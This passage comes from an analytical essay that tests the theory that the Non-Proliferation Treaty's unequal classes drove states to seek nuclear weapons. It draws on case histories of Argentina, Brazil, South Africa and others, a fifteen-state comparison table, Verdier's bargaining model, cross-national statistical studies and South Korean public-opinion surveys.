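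The lawmakers who now want a bomb mostly argue from deterrence. Kamran Ghazanfari said that nuclear powers have never used the weapon against one another because each fears retaliation, and that Iran needs the same protection. A government that believed this would want a bomb whether the treaty allowed weapons to five states, all states or none. Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, who sits on parliament's security committee, has argued that if Iran changes its policy, it should build a bomb first and leave the treaty afterwards (Outlook India's *Iran Reaffirms NPT Commitment As Hardliners Push For Nuclear Bomb*). American officials worried in 1968 that a member might do almost the same thing.

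A defender of the exclusion theory could argue that the division into classes matters indirectly, because marking Iran as a state that must not have the bomb gave its enemies a justification for attacking it. The attacks may now push Iran towards a weapon, in which case enforcing the ban will have helped to cause proliferation. But a treaty that banned the bomb for everyone would also need enforcing, and Iran's enemies could still have bombed suspected violations. The inequality would be a better explanation if Iran refused a deal that ended the war, lifted the blockade and left it free to enrich uranium like Japan, and said it was refusing because five other states were keeping their nuclear weapons. No Iranian official is known to have made such a deal conditional on those states disarming.

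## Why did most states that called the treaty unjust not build weapons?

Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea built nuclear weapons, and Iran enriched enough uranium to cause a long crisis. These countries alone are a poor test of whether resentment of the treaty leads to a bomb, because other governments felt the same resentment and built nothing. More than thirty states have explored acquiring nuclear weapons, according to *Durable institution under fire*, but only nine have them now.

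Many of the later objectors had once accepted a two-class rule in principle. In 1961 the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution (Potter 2010, *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint*) that called for an agreement to stop states without nuclear weapons from acquiring them and to stop nuclear-armed states from helping them do so. Argentina, Brazil and India, all UN members, did not vote against it. Their objections to the treaty seven years later were largely about what the nuclear powers would give in return.

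### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil are the best comparison with India. All three had ambitious nuclear scientists and a neighboring rival, and all three abstained when the General Assembly approved the treaty in 1968. Argentina and Brazil then stayed outside it for more than 25 years.

Argentina opened Latin America's first nuclear power station in 1974. It also worked on enriching uranium and separating plutonium in plants closed to foreign inspectors. But Federico Merke writes in the Carnegie Endowment's *Perspectives on the Evolving Nuclear Order* (2016) that Argentina never made the political decision to develop nuclear weapons.

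Brazil bought reactors and fuel technology from West Germany in 1975 and accepted inspections of them. Its armed forces then started a secret, uninspected parallel programme, and in 1987 the government announced that Brazil could enrich uranium. In September 1990 President Fernando Collor publicly closed a deep shaft that the air force had apparently dug for a nuclear test at one of its bases in the Amazon.

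Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, says that both Argentina and Brazil began weapons programmes during these years. That seems too strong for Argentina. It is true of Brazil only if a shaft and an enrichment plant count as a weapons programme when no president has ordered a bomb. Debs and Monteiro (2016), in *Nuclear Politics*, quote Admiral Maximiano da Fonseca, Brazil's navy minister from 1979 to 1984, who said that building a bomb there "would be stupid. We have no threats." His navy was then starting secret enrichment work, so he had reason to sound harmless. But he was probably right about the threats, since Brazil and Argentina had not fought each other since the 1850s.

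In 1982 Argentina lost the Falklands War to Britain, one of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, and a British nuclear-powered submarine sank an Argentine cruiser. If resentment of the nuclear powers were enough to make a state build a bomb, we would expect Argentina to have started one then. It announced in 1983 that it could enrich uranium, but it had begun building the plant before the war, and neither the departing generals nor the civilians who replaced them ordered a weapon.

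Argentina and Brazil were rivals, but their military governments signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980. Civilian presidents took over in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985. The presidents visited each other's enrichment plants in 1987 and 1988. In 1991 the two countries set up a joint agency, ABACC, through which they inspect each other's nuclear plants. That December they also agreed to let the IAEA inspect all their nuclear material. Under an arrangement between equals, they had accepted almost everything the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires of a non-nuclear-weapon state, several years before either joined it. This order of events suggests that they cared whether the rules treated them equally, and that their complaint about inequality was at least partly sincere.

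The Non-Proliferation Treaty's unequal rules cannot have been the only reason Argentina and Brazil stayed out of it, because for a quarter of a century both governments also avoided being bound by a treaty with equal rules. The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco bans nuclear weapons throughout Latin America and exempts no country in the region. According to *The Nuclear Club*, Alfonso García Robles, the Mexican diplomat who led the work on it, told the United Nations that its lack of discrimination made it "far superior" to the draft Non-Proliferation Treaty. Argentina did not join until 1994. Brazil ratified it in 1968, but on terms that kept it from taking effect there until 1994. Both governments may have wanted to keep the right to peaceful nuclear explosions, which they had defended during the negotiations, or simply to keep their options open.

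Argentina joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. The treaty still had the same two classes of states as in 1968, and the 1995 conference had made them permanent by the time Brazil joined. Merke explains Argentina's accession as part of a turn towards the West, especially the United States. The government opened the economy and gave up its Condor missile project, over the objections of the armed forces and the nuclear research agencies.

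Argentina still calls the rules unequal, decades after it last had uninspected nuclear plants. It refuses the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives IAEA inspectors wider powers, because the protocol would add to the duties of non-nuclear-weapon states while the five nuclear-weapon states keep their arsenals. In 2011 Argentina and Brazil got the Nuclear Suppliers Group to accept their joint inspections as a substitute for the protocol.

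### South Africa's six bombs

South Africa built nuclear weapons outside the treaty and then gave them up, although the treaty had not changed. It assembled six bombs between 1980 and 1989 and stored them in pieces at a secret site. According to Sagan, if Soviet-backed forces threatened the country, the government planned to announce that it had the bomb and, if necessary, drop one over the ocean as a test. It hoped the shock would bring the United States in on its side. The plan fits what De Klerk told parliament in 1993, that South Africa "could not rely on outside assistance should it be attacked", because the bombs were meant to extract protection that nobody had promised.

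As noted above, De Klerk's explanation doesn't account for the research that began before Cuban troops arrived in Angola. The most likely alternative is that an ambitious nuclear establishment wanted new projects, which also has nothing to do with the treaty's two classes. South Africa's public doubts about the treaty mostly concerned inspectors prying into its uranium industry. It also kept its bombs secret, which no government would do if it wanted them as proof of equal rank.

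Accounts also differ on why South Africa dismantled its weapons. De Klerk pointed to the end of the Soviet threat, including a ceasefire in the region. Kutchesfahani puts more weight on de Klerk's wish, from 1989, to make South Africa a respected country again and end the sanctions against apartheid. De Klerk thought this required both political reform and joining the treaty. Both reasons probably mattered. By the time South Africa joined as a non-nuclear-weapon state in July 1991, membership in the treaty's lower class had become a way back into international society.

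### Objectors who joined and members who cheated

Sweden wanted the treaty to include disarmament measures, and it could have built a bomb. Potter notes that American intelligence in 1957 expected the first Swedish weapons in about 1961. Verdier reports that in 1963 Prime Minister Tage Erlander told the Americans that Sweden could develop them "rather quickly and quite easily". Erlander said that his government did not want to, but that this would depend on whether West Germany got the bomb. He hoped that the great powers would "put the lid on" the number of nuclear states, because that would keep West Germany from getting the bomb and spare Sweden the decision. Sweden ratified the treaty in 1970 and ended its weapons research in 1972.

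Moscow opposed a jointly owned NATO nuclear force because it feared a West German bomb, according to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023). Many West Germans were furious about the treaty, and the finance minister, Franz Josef Strauss, compared it to the Treaty of Versailles. West Germany signed in 1969 and ratified in 1975. The usual explanation is that NATO's protection made a German bomb unnecessary. *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, Gerzhoy's history of the years from 1954 to 1969, argues that protection may not have been enough by itself and suggests that Washington may also have had to threaten to withdraw it.

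Japan also complained that the treaty was discriminatory, and although it signed in 1970, it did not ratify until 1976. It also had an American guarantee, but Potter cites Solingen's finding that Japanese interest in the bomb did not rise and fall with Japan's confidence in that guarantee. Solingen's own theory, that governments which depend on foreign trade avoid the bomb, explains Japan's restraint at least as well as the guarantee does.

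Switzerland belonged to no alliance and did not much like the treaty. It signed in 1969, announced that it would wait for others to ratify, and ratified in 1977, when 99 states had done so. Kutchesfahani attributes this to the growing norm against proliferation. But Switzerland may also have waited because it was a small country that wanted its neighbours bound first, and West Germany and Italy had both ratified in 1975. Switzerland kept a committee on the weapons option until 1988, so it does not seem to have relied entirely on the norm.

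Iraq and Libya did the reverse, joining early, in 1969 and 1975, and then breaking the rules. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein started a secret weapons programme. Verdier reports that it employed 7,000 people and stayed hidden from Western inspectors for nearly a decade. Libya bought enrichment equipment from A. Q. Khan's smuggling network and gave up its programme in 2003. *The New Multilateralism and Nonproliferation* (Solingen, 1995) distinguishes between formal and effective commitment to the rules: "Iraq is no Costa Rica". A government that intends to cheat gains little by denouncing the treaty, since open criticism attracts more suspicion than quiet membership.

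### Fifteen states compared

The table compares these countries with the five that have their own sections. The second column shows whether a government prominently complained that the treaty is unfair to the treaty's lower class of states. The entries in that column are rough judgements, as are those on threats and guarantees.

| State | Objected to unequal rules? | Joined | Main military threat | Outside guarantee | Outcome |
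|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | Yes | 1995 | Slight, apart from the 1982 war | Inter-American defence pact | Enrichment, no bomb |
| Brazil | Yes | 1998 | Slight | Inter-American defence pact | Enrichment, no bomb |
| Mexico | Yes | 1969 | None | Inter-American defence pact | No weapons programme |
| Sweden | Yes | 1970 | Soviet Union | None | Weapons research, no bomb |
| Switzerland | Yes | 1977 | Soviet bloc, at a distance | None | Studies, no bomb |
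| West Germany | Yes | 1975 | Soviet Union | NATO | No bomb |
| Japan | Yes | 1976 | Soviet Union, China | United States | No bomb |
| India | Yes | Never | China, Pakistan | None formal | Bomb |
| Pakistan | Yes, but mainly about India | Never | India | None it trusted | Bomb |
| Iran | At times | 1970 | Iraq, later Israel and the United States | None | No known bomb |
| South Africa | Little | 1991 | Soviet-backed forces | None | Six bombs, dismantled |
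| Israel | No | Never | Arab neighbours | None formal | Bomb |
| North Korea | Hardly | 1985 (left 2003) | United States | Soviet and Chinese, fading | Bomb |
| Iraq | Little | 1969 | Iran, Israel | None it trusted | Secret programme, no bomb |
| Libya | Little | 1975 | Several hostile states | None it trusted | Secret programme, no bomb |

Ten of the fifteen states in the table objected to the treaty, and two of those ten built the bomb. The proportion among all objecting states is certainly lower, because the table includes every state that built one after 1968 but leaves out dozens of non-aligned governments that made the same complaint and never had a weapons programme. On this record, knowing that a government objected to the treaty barely helps predict whether it will build a weapon.

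Of the five states in the table that objected little or not at all, three built the bomb and two ran secret programmes, a worse record than that of the states that objected more. The table also leaves out more than a hundred treaty members that objected little or not at all and never tried to build a weapon, so it doesn't show that silent states are more likely to seek one. The five do show that a government can want the bomb badly without objecting much to the treaty's two classes.

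Threats and security guarantees better explain which states built weapons. All five that did faced an enemy they took seriously and had no protector they trusted. But Sweden gave up its weapons program in much the same position, and Switzerland did so in a fairly similar one. Danger without protection seems to have been close to necessary for building a bomb, but it was plainly not sufficient.

Whether a state objected to the treaty is a better guide to when it joined than to whether it built weapons. Of the eight objectors without a bomb, Mexico, Sweden and Iran had ratified by 1970, and the other five joined seven to thirty years after 1968. Some of that delay had other causes, such as disputes over the inspection of European industry. Verdier finds that Latin American allies of the United States joined later than his theory predicts, and his only ready explanation is a "love-hate relation"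 with Washington. Resentment may well have kept governments out of the treaty for years without making them want a weapon.

### Pressure from both superpowers

In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, Coe and Vaynman (2015) use a game-theoretic model to explain why so few states built the bomb. Earlier writers had described the treaty either as a grand bargain, which states join because they gain from it, or as a cartel, which the nuclear powers impose. Coe and Vaynman argue that it had to be both. Some governments would build the bomb whatever others did, so the superpowers had to work together to coerce them. If only one superpower enforced the rule, the other could exploit its restraint. But enforcement takes resources, and the superpowers could sustain it only because most states complied willingly.

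South Africa shows that foreign pressure could disrupt a weapons program without ending it. In August 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted what looked like a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert. The Soviet Union alerted the United States, and South Africa abandoned the site under pressure from several governments. It still went on to build six bombs, though it never openly tested one.

Coe and Vaynman trace the superpowers' cooperation to their trouble with newly nuclear allies, the United States with France and the Soviet Union with China. The historian Leopoldo Nuti disagrees in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017). He thinks that Soviet leaders worried about Germany all along, and that the Soviet Union's growing ability to strike American territory brought the superpowers together. Even if he is right about why they cooperated, their pressure could still have restrained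 other states. Coe and Vaynman's theory also implies that willing states held back partly because they expected the superpowers to restrain their rivals. Erlander's remarks about Germany illustrate that expectation.

Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, argues that the United States and the Soviet Union kept other states from getting the bomb by limiting competition among sellers of nuclear technology. This probably helps explain Libya, which had money but little industry. It explains less about Sweden, West Germany and Japan, which had plenty of engineers, or about Argentina and Brazil, which learned to enrich uranium despite these limits.

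If superpower pressure was a major reason that objectors did not build weapons, their past restraint may be a poor guide to what they will do in the future. Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023), in *The End of Inhibition*, argue that American policy against proliferation is losing its effect, and Petrovics (2026) writes that great-power cooperation against proliferation has broken down in recent years.

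### What it cost to bring a state in

Verdier's model gives the inducements a price. Two rival states each decide whether to arm. Let *z* be the advantage that a state gains if it alone has the bomb, and the loss it suffers if only its rival does. Let *c* be the cost of building the bomb, *d* the harm done by sanctions on states that stay out, and *a* the reward for joining. Suppose the rival has already joined. A state that joins too gets *a*, while one that stays out and arms gets *z* − *c* − *d*. It therefore joins if

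*a* ≥ *z* − *c* − *d*.

The condition turns out to be the same if the rival arms. (A second condition, which deals with cheating, depends on how good the inspectors are.)

Some invented numbers show how this sorts states into groups. In this example, building the bomb costs 4 and sanctions do 2 units of harm. If a mild rivalry makes the bomb worth 5 to a state, building it would leave the state 1 worse off, so it joins without any reward. A state that values the bomb at 10 needs a reward of 4 to join, and one that values it at 30 needs 24. The superpowers may decide that 24 is more than the state's restraint is worth to them, in which case they leave it out and impose the sanctions.

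Verdier finds examples of all three outcomes. The treaty's standard terms were enough for Mexico, Peru, Senegal and others at peace with their neighbours. Other states needed a private deal. When South Korea planned to buy a French plant for separating plutonium, for example, the United States threatened to stop supplying a reactor then under construction and promised to keep its troops in the country, and South Korea dropped the purchase. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out of the treaty. Verdier puts Argentina and Brazil among the states that demanded too much in return for joining, which is hard to reconcile with Fonseca's remark about having no threats.

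### Was the grievance outweighed?

A defender of the exclusion theory can accept all of this and reply that resentment did push states towards the bomb, but the superpowers' alliances, reactors and threats pushed harder the other way. Verdier's formula has no term for resentment, but adding one, *g*, means that a state joins if *a* ≥ *z* − *c* − *d* + *g*. If *g* is 1, the state with the mild rivalry now needs an *a* of 0 and still joins for nothing, while the state that needed 4 now needs 5. Resentment leads a state to build a bomb only if it was already close to refusing.

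This reply is partly right, and it fits the middle version of the claim. Argentina and Brazil's long absence from the treaty is what we would expect if *g* were modest. It also left both countries free to enrich uranium without inspectors for years, which was dangerous even if nobody meant to build a bomb.

Two things count against a large *g*. First, states that the superpowers offered almost nothing still held back. Mexico, which objected as eloquently as anyone, got no security guarantee for joining beyond the one it already had, and Sweden and Switzerland got none. Second, enforcement lapsed for a while. By Verdier's account, the Nuclear Suppliers Group stopped meeting for thirteen years after 1977, and sellers competed for customers. If only outside pressure had been holding resentful states back, we would expect Argentina and Brazil to have gone ahead in those years. Both could enrich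 uranium by the end of that period, but their presidents were touring each other's plants instead. This is about as close to an experiment as the history offers, though it is not a clean one, because Washington still pressed both countries directly.

A share in making the rules can apparently satisfy, at least in part, a government that resents being shut out of the process, even when it remains barred from the bomb. In their introduction to the Carnegie Endowment volume, Toby Dalton and his co-authors write that Argentina, Brazil, China, India and Pakistan care most about access to peaceful nuclear technology, despite their speeches about disarmament. They add that such states now tend to regard advanced technology and a seat in the export-control groups as more legitimate marks of status than nuclear weapons. Argentina joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1994 and was chairing it by 2015.

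## What do cross-national statistics and surveys show?

Fifteen hand-picked states are a small and possibly biased sample. Political scientists have tried to do better by comparing nearly every country to find what the states that sought nuclear weapons had in common. Other researchers have polled the public or run experiments on status and fairness. This work helps explain which states sought the bomb and which joined the treaty, but it is very hard to infer from it what effect the treaty's two classes had.

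### One row per country and year

In the usual table, each row is one country in one year, so Pakistan has separate rows for 1972 and 1973. Some columns hold factors that might affect the outcome, such as income, industry, recent military disputes, protection by a nuclear-armed ally and membership of the treaty. Another column records the outcome, which is whether the country was doing nothing, exploring nuclear weapons (studying whether and how to build them), pursuing them (working to build them after a political decision) or acquiring them. A statistical model then estimates how the chance of an outcome changes when one factor changes and the others stay the same.

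Singh and Way built a dataset of this kind, with three stages on the path to a weapon, for *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation* (2004). They relied partly on hazard models, which estimate a country's chance of reaching a stage in a given year if it has not already done so. Proliferation was strongly associated with a country's level of economic development, a threatening environment, the lack of a great-power security guarantee and weak integration in the world economy. Development presumably matters because a bomb takes money and engineers. The findings on threats and guarantees fit Sagan's security model, and the finding on economic integration fits Solingen's theory about trade.

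Jo and Gartzke (2007), in *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, examined separately which states had nuclear weapons programmes and which had weapons. Security concerns helped to explain both, along with technical ability for programmes, and economic capacity and domestic politics for weapons. They found that treaty members were less likely than non-members to start a programme, yet the treaty had not reduced proliferation in the world as a whole. These findings can both be true if the treaty mostly attracted countries that were not going to build weapons anyway.

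Jo and Gartzke tried to measure status by marking which countries were major or regional powers. This is a poor measure of resentment at being excluded. Powerful countries have more money, more scientists and often more enemies, and any of these could explain why a country built the bomb. The measure also covers only a country's actual rank, while resentment depends on how far that rank falls below the one its leaders think it deserves.

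A dissertation by Goulart at the University of Georgia studies how "traumatic events" affect a state's decision to pursue nuclear weapons. He defines these as sudden outside shocks that make a state see its international position as worse than before. Pakistan's defeat in 1971 is an obvious example. The treaty might have been another for a proud government, but it would have affected every non-nuclear state at about the same time, so its effect is hard to separate from everything else that happened around 1968.

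*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) used a dataset of more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. It found that countries that received peaceful nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced threats. This suggests that supplying nuclear technology carried a greater risk of proliferation than refusing it, contrary to the idea that refusal drives states to build their own. But a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for reactors, which may explain some of the association.

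### How well do the models predict?

Only ten states have acquired nuclear weapons, counting South Africa. *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (Bell 2016) assesses 31 variables that earlier researchers had considered significant causes of proliferation, about three for every state that built a bomb. With so few cases, a researcher can find a combination of variables that fits the past well and is still wrong.

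Bell tested the variables in three ways. He first used *extreme bounds analysis*, which meant running many models with different combinations of variables to check whether each result survived. He also used *cross-validation*, fitting a model to some of the cases and then predicting the rest with it. The third method was *random forests*, which builds many decision trees, each dividing the data by whichever variables best separate the outcomes, to find relationships that simpler models miss. Only a minority of the variables explained the existing pattern well, and even fewer improved predictions.

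Solingen and Malnight (2023), in *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies*, broadly accept these results, though they think specialists already knew how limited the models were. They also repeat Bell's warning that a weak correlation does not prove a variable has no effect. The effect may be indirect, or the researcher may have measured the variable badly. Military threats, for example, affect decisions only through how leaders interpret them.

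Their example of bad measurement is trade. Researchers often test Solingen's theory using a country's ratio of trade to national income, but the theory is about what a governing coalition wants. South Korea's president Park Chung-hee chose to open his country to the world economy in 1964, when it still traded very little. Park later started a secret weapons programme, which is a little awkward for the theory, but the measurement problem is real. Resentment of the treaty would be even harder to measure, and the usual datasets don't include it.

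The results can also depend on how programmes are dated. India's can defensibly be placed before or after 1968, and with so few programmes in the table, moving one can change a result about the treaty. Solingen and Malnight, like Bell, also object that most models assume a cause has the same effect in every period. That assumption matters a good deal here because the treaty's ranking of states could not have had its full effect in 1955.

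### Sanctions that nobody had to impose

*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014) shows how an effective policy can look useless in such data. Congress passed laws in the late 1970s that made the threat of American sanctions against new nuclear programmes credible. Since then, Miller finds, sanctions have generally failed to stop programmes already under way, but the threat of them has kept other states from starting. Governments that depended on the United States for trade or protection could see what they would lose. Those that went ahead were mostly isolated regimes that had less to lose and were also the least likely to give in once sanctions arrived.

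Suppose ten governments consider building the bomb. Eight depend heavily on Washington and drop the idea because they fear sanctions. The other two go ahead and continue after sanctions are imposed. A researcher who counted only imposed sanctions would conclude that they failed both times, even though the threat of sanctions deterred the other eight governments.

Miller tested the argument on a global sample covering 1950 to 2000, a dataset of American sanctions, and the histories of South Korea and Taiwan. He concludes that the threat of sanctions contributed to a fall in the rate at which states began to pursue nuclear weapons. The treaty's two classes stayed the same during that time, so any resentment they caused was not strong enough to stop the rate from falling. Resentment may still have pushed states towards the bomb, but less strongly than sanctions deterred them. Miller's results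 don't settle this, because he measured how much states depended on the United States, not how they felt about the treaty.

### Members and non-members

*Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, divides researchers into optimists and pessimists about the effect of treaty membership. Optimists argue that inspections make cheating easier to detect and therefore riskier. They add that membership strengthens people within a country who want to comply, such as the operators of nuclear power stations, whose business would suffer if their country broke the rules. Pessimists reply that states join because they already have little interest in the bomb, so the treaty doesn't constrain them. They also note that the treaty has no enforcement mechanism of its own.

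CSIS cautiously agrees with the optimists, partly because inspectors have given governments information to base sanctions and threats on. Fear of discovery may also have stopped some programmes before they began, though nobody can observe such cases.

The statistical record is mixed. Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016), in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, counted 13 earlier quantitative studies of the treaty and proliferation. Six found that the treaty was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. The studies are not 13 independent tests, because they examined much the same countries and the same few cases of proliferation. But none of them appears to have found clearly that the treaty was associated with *more* proliferation.

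Fuhrmann and Lupu then tried to address the pessimists' objection. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty, given its characteristics. They then used a technique called *matching*, which pairs similar country-years in which one country had joined and the other had not. If two countries both had, say, a 70 percent estimated chance of ratifying but only one ratified, comparing what they did afterwards gives better evidence about the treaty than comparing India with Costa Rica. Finally, they ran a regression on the matched sample.

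CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* estimated that a non-member had a 6.65 percent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, nearly six times a member's 1.14 percent. If *p* is the chance of starting in one year and the years are independent, the chance of starting at least once in ten years is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which is about 50 percent for a non-member and 11 percent for a member.

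| | Chance in one year | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Non-member | 6.65% | 1 − 0.9335¹⁰ ≈ 50% |
| Member | 1.14% | 1 − 0.9886¹⁰ ≈ 11% |

The 50 percent figure cannot describe the average country outside the treaty. In 1977, with 99 ratifications, roughly fifty states were still outside. If each had a 6.65 percent chance per year of starting a weapons programme, about three new programmes would have begun every year, and the actual number was far lower. The estimate presumably applies to states like those in the matched sample, which would leave out many countries that could never have built a bomb.

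### What the matching may have missed

Matching works only if the characteristics in the table capture how much a government wants the bomb, which governments have reason to hide. As CSIS points out, a state that joined reluctantly, under pressure from allies, will try to look like one that never wanted nuclear weapons. A third state may have joined sincerely, then come under new leaders who regret it but fear that expelling the inspectors would reveal this. All three appear in the table as members. Under the exclusion theory, a fourth state might have had no interest in the bomb until the treaty gave it a lower status than China, and it would be just as hard to identify.

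An invented example shows how much hidden intentions could explain. In it, the treaty changes nobody's behaviour, but governments that secretly want the bomb tend to stay out, so one non-member in five wants it and only one member in 29 does. Each government that wants the bomb has a one-in-three chance of starting a programme in any year, and the rest never start one. The risk in the first year would then be about 6.7 percent for non-members and 1.1 percent for members, almost exactly the figures that Fuhrmann and Lupu estimated.

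The same example shows why the ten-year figures hold only if the years are independent. Nearly all the governments that wanted the bomb would start within the decade, but the other four-fifths of non-members never would. The ten-year risk for non-members as a group would therefore be about 20 percent, rather than the 50 percent calculated by treating the years as independent.

Fuhrmann and Lupu found that a hidden factor would have to be quite strong to reverse their result. That would be reassuring for most hidden factors, but a secret decision to build a bomb is about as strong as a factor could be, since it affects both whether a government signs and what it does next. Israel and India stayed out of the treaty partly to protect a nuclear option, which suggests that this problem arises in practice.

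States that might want a bomb also tend to stay out of regional treaties that ban nuclear weapons for every country in the zone. Fuhrmann and Li, in *Legalizing Nuclear Abandonment*, studied all 109 states that could join such a treaty and found that those with military conflicts or nuclear-related resources were less likely to ratify. States that expected future conflict with the nuclear powers were more likely to ratify, perhaps because the treaties come with protocols in which the nuclear powers promise not to use nuclear weapons against members. Since states that might want a bomb tend to avoid even treaties that treat every member alike, a state's refusal to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty is poor evidence that it objected to the treaty's inequality.

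CSIS calls the treaty's effect on proliferation a possible "fundamentally unidentified question", a term from the economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke for a question that no available data could answer. It still regards Fuhrmann and Lupu's study as the most credible statistical answer so far. That seems fair, and membership probably restrains some states, but how many is much less certain than the figures of 6.65 and 1.14 percent suggest.

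### Why none of this tests the exclusion motive

Even a perfect estimate of the effect of membership would not show the effect of the treaty's inequality. Members and non-members differ in their duties, inspections and access to technology, but neither group belongs to the privileged five, so the inequality could have angered both equally.

Suppose the ranking added one percentage point to every non-nuclear state's yearly risk. Without it, the non-members' 6.65 percent would have been 5.65, and the members' 1.14 percent would have been 0.14. The gap between the two groups would be 5.51 points either way, so it cannot show whether the ranking had no effect or caused most of the members' programmes.

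Jo and Gartzke found that the treaty did not reduce proliferation in the world as a whole. This could mean that it did very little, or that inspections restrained some states while resentment provoked others. Comparing the years before and after 1968, when the treaty introduced its two classes of states, cannot show which, because too much else changed. Within about ten years of the treaty's opening for signature, the superpowers began to cooperate against proliferation, suppliers tightened their rules after India's nuclear explosion, and Congress passed its sanctions laws.

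Testing the exclusion theory would require seeing what the same states would do if they faced the same threats and inspectors under a global treaty that gave no state special permission to have nuclear weapons. No state has ever decided whether to build the bomb under those conditions. The regional treaties come closest, but their members also live with the worldwide division into two classes.

### Data that would test it

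A useful dataset would measure how much each government cared about its rank before it learned the treaty's terms. Historians could code this from cabinet minutes and private letters written before about 1965, without knowing which governments later sought the bomb. Public speeches would not be suitable, for the reasons given earlier. The dataset would also need the variables in existing datasets, above all threats, guarantees and technical ability.

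If the exclusion theory is right, governments that cared most about rank should have become more likely to seek weapons after the treaty appeared, relative to equally capable and equally threatened governments that cared less. Suppose the yearly risk fell from 4 to 3 percent among the governments that cared less but rose from 4 to 5 percent among those that cared most. The researcher would estimate the ranking's effect as the difference between these changes, 2 percentage points. That estimate would be wrong if something else, such as China's arrival as a nuclear power, had affected the two groups differently in those years.

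Later changes in the rules could also help test whether resentment of the two classes led states to seek the bomb. The treaty's permanent extension in 1995 made the classes look more lasting, and the nuclear suppliers' 2008 waiver for India improved its treatment but not that of Pakistan, which is also outside the treaty. Each change could have increased resentment more in some governments than in others, and a researcher could check whether weapons work sped up where resentment grew most. But so few new programmes have begun since 1995 that even good records from every government might yield too few cases for a statistical test. An answer would probably have to come from a few governments whose cabinet discussions are well documented.

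### What South Koreans say when asked why

Surveys avoid the shortage of cases, because a pollster can ask 1,500 people about a bomb their country has not built. South Korea is a good place for such surveys because it has belonged to the treaty since 1975, has an American security guarantee, could build nuclear weapons fairly quickly and borders North Korea, which already has them.

The Asan Institute for Policy Studies in Seoul found that a little over half of South Koreans favoured a national bomb in 2010 and about three-quarters did in 2025. The treaty's two classes did not change between those years, so they cannot explain the rise. Over the same period, North Korea's arsenal grew a great deal and South Koreans had new reasons to doubt American protection.

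In *Thinking Nuclear*, a survey for the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, Dalton, Friedhoff and Kim (2022) found that 71 percent of respondents supported a South Korean bomb. Asked for the main reason, 39 percent chose defence against threats other than North Korea, presumably China above all, 26 percent chose their country's prestige, and 23 percent chose the North Korean threat. Threats together were well ahead of prestige, but more people chose prestige than the North Korean threat, which South Korean politicians talk about most.

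That 26 percent is the best polling evidence that rank matters to ordinary people in a country that could build the bomb. But it does not show that they want a bomb because the treaty excludes their country. People may think a bomb would bring prestige even without a treaty reserving it for five states, as French leaders did in the 1950s. The survey also had no question about whether they would still want one if every country had to disarm.

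When respondents to the same survey had to choose, 67 percent preferred a South Korean arsenal and only 9 percent preferred American nuclear weapons based in their country. They may have been refusing to remain in the lower class under someone else's protection, or they may have worried that a future American president could remove the American weapons. Sukin (2020), in *Credible Nuclear Security Commitments Can Backfire*, reports a survey experiment in which South Koreans who had reason to think the American nuclear guarantee was *more* credible could become more supportive of a national bomb, apparently because they feared that Washington might use nuclear weapons recklessly on their behalf. If so, the guarantee test is harder to interpret, because people can also reject American protection out of fear of what Washington would do.

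The people who would advise on the decision are less supportive of a bomb than the public. Victor Cha surveyed South Korean officials, scholars and other specialists in 2024 and found that only about a third supported a national bomb. They may be more aware that building one would bring sanctions and damage the alliance. Their views are probably a better guide to what a government would do, though an elected president could not indefinitely ignore the three-quarters of voters who favor a bomb.

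### Experiments on status and fairness

For *Losing Face and Sinking Costs* (2015), an experimental study of status in international politics, Renshon recruited senior political and military leaders, which is unusual in a field that mostly studies students. He made some of them worry about losing status, then had the participants decide whether to keep investing in a failing venture. Those who feared losing status were more inclined to keep investing. Feeling powerful reduced this effect.

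His result fits the middle version of the claim better than the strong one, because fear of losing face made leaders persist with something they had already started but did not give them a new ambition. Feroz Khan similarly says that foreign opposition made Pakistan's programme more precious. The stakes in a classroom exercise are tiny compared with those of a nuclear programme, and the participants faced no military threat from a neighbour.

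In *Status Deficits and War* (2016), Renshon compared the diplomatic recognition each state received with the amount expected from its material power. States with less recognition than expected were more likely to start wars and lesser military disputes. This measure comes closer to resentment than classifying countries as major powers does. A researcher could add it to a proliferation dataset, but it would show only whether a state lacked the respect its power might justify, which might have little to do with the treaty.

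Older experiments on fairness use the *ultimatum game*, which the economist Werner Güth and his colleagues introduced in 1982. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. A player who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers below about a fifth of the total, giving up money to avoid accepting an insulting share.

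Refusing an offer in the game corresponds to staying out of the treaty. Building a weapon is a separate and much more expensive act with no equivalent in the game, so the game doesn't show that states will build bombs to protest against an unfair treaty. Based on the game, we would expect governments like those of Argentina and Brazil, which stayed out for decades and built no bomb. The sacred-values experiments in Iran are closer to the subject, but they varied the rewards and penalties attached to a nuclear deal and did not vary the fairness of the rules.

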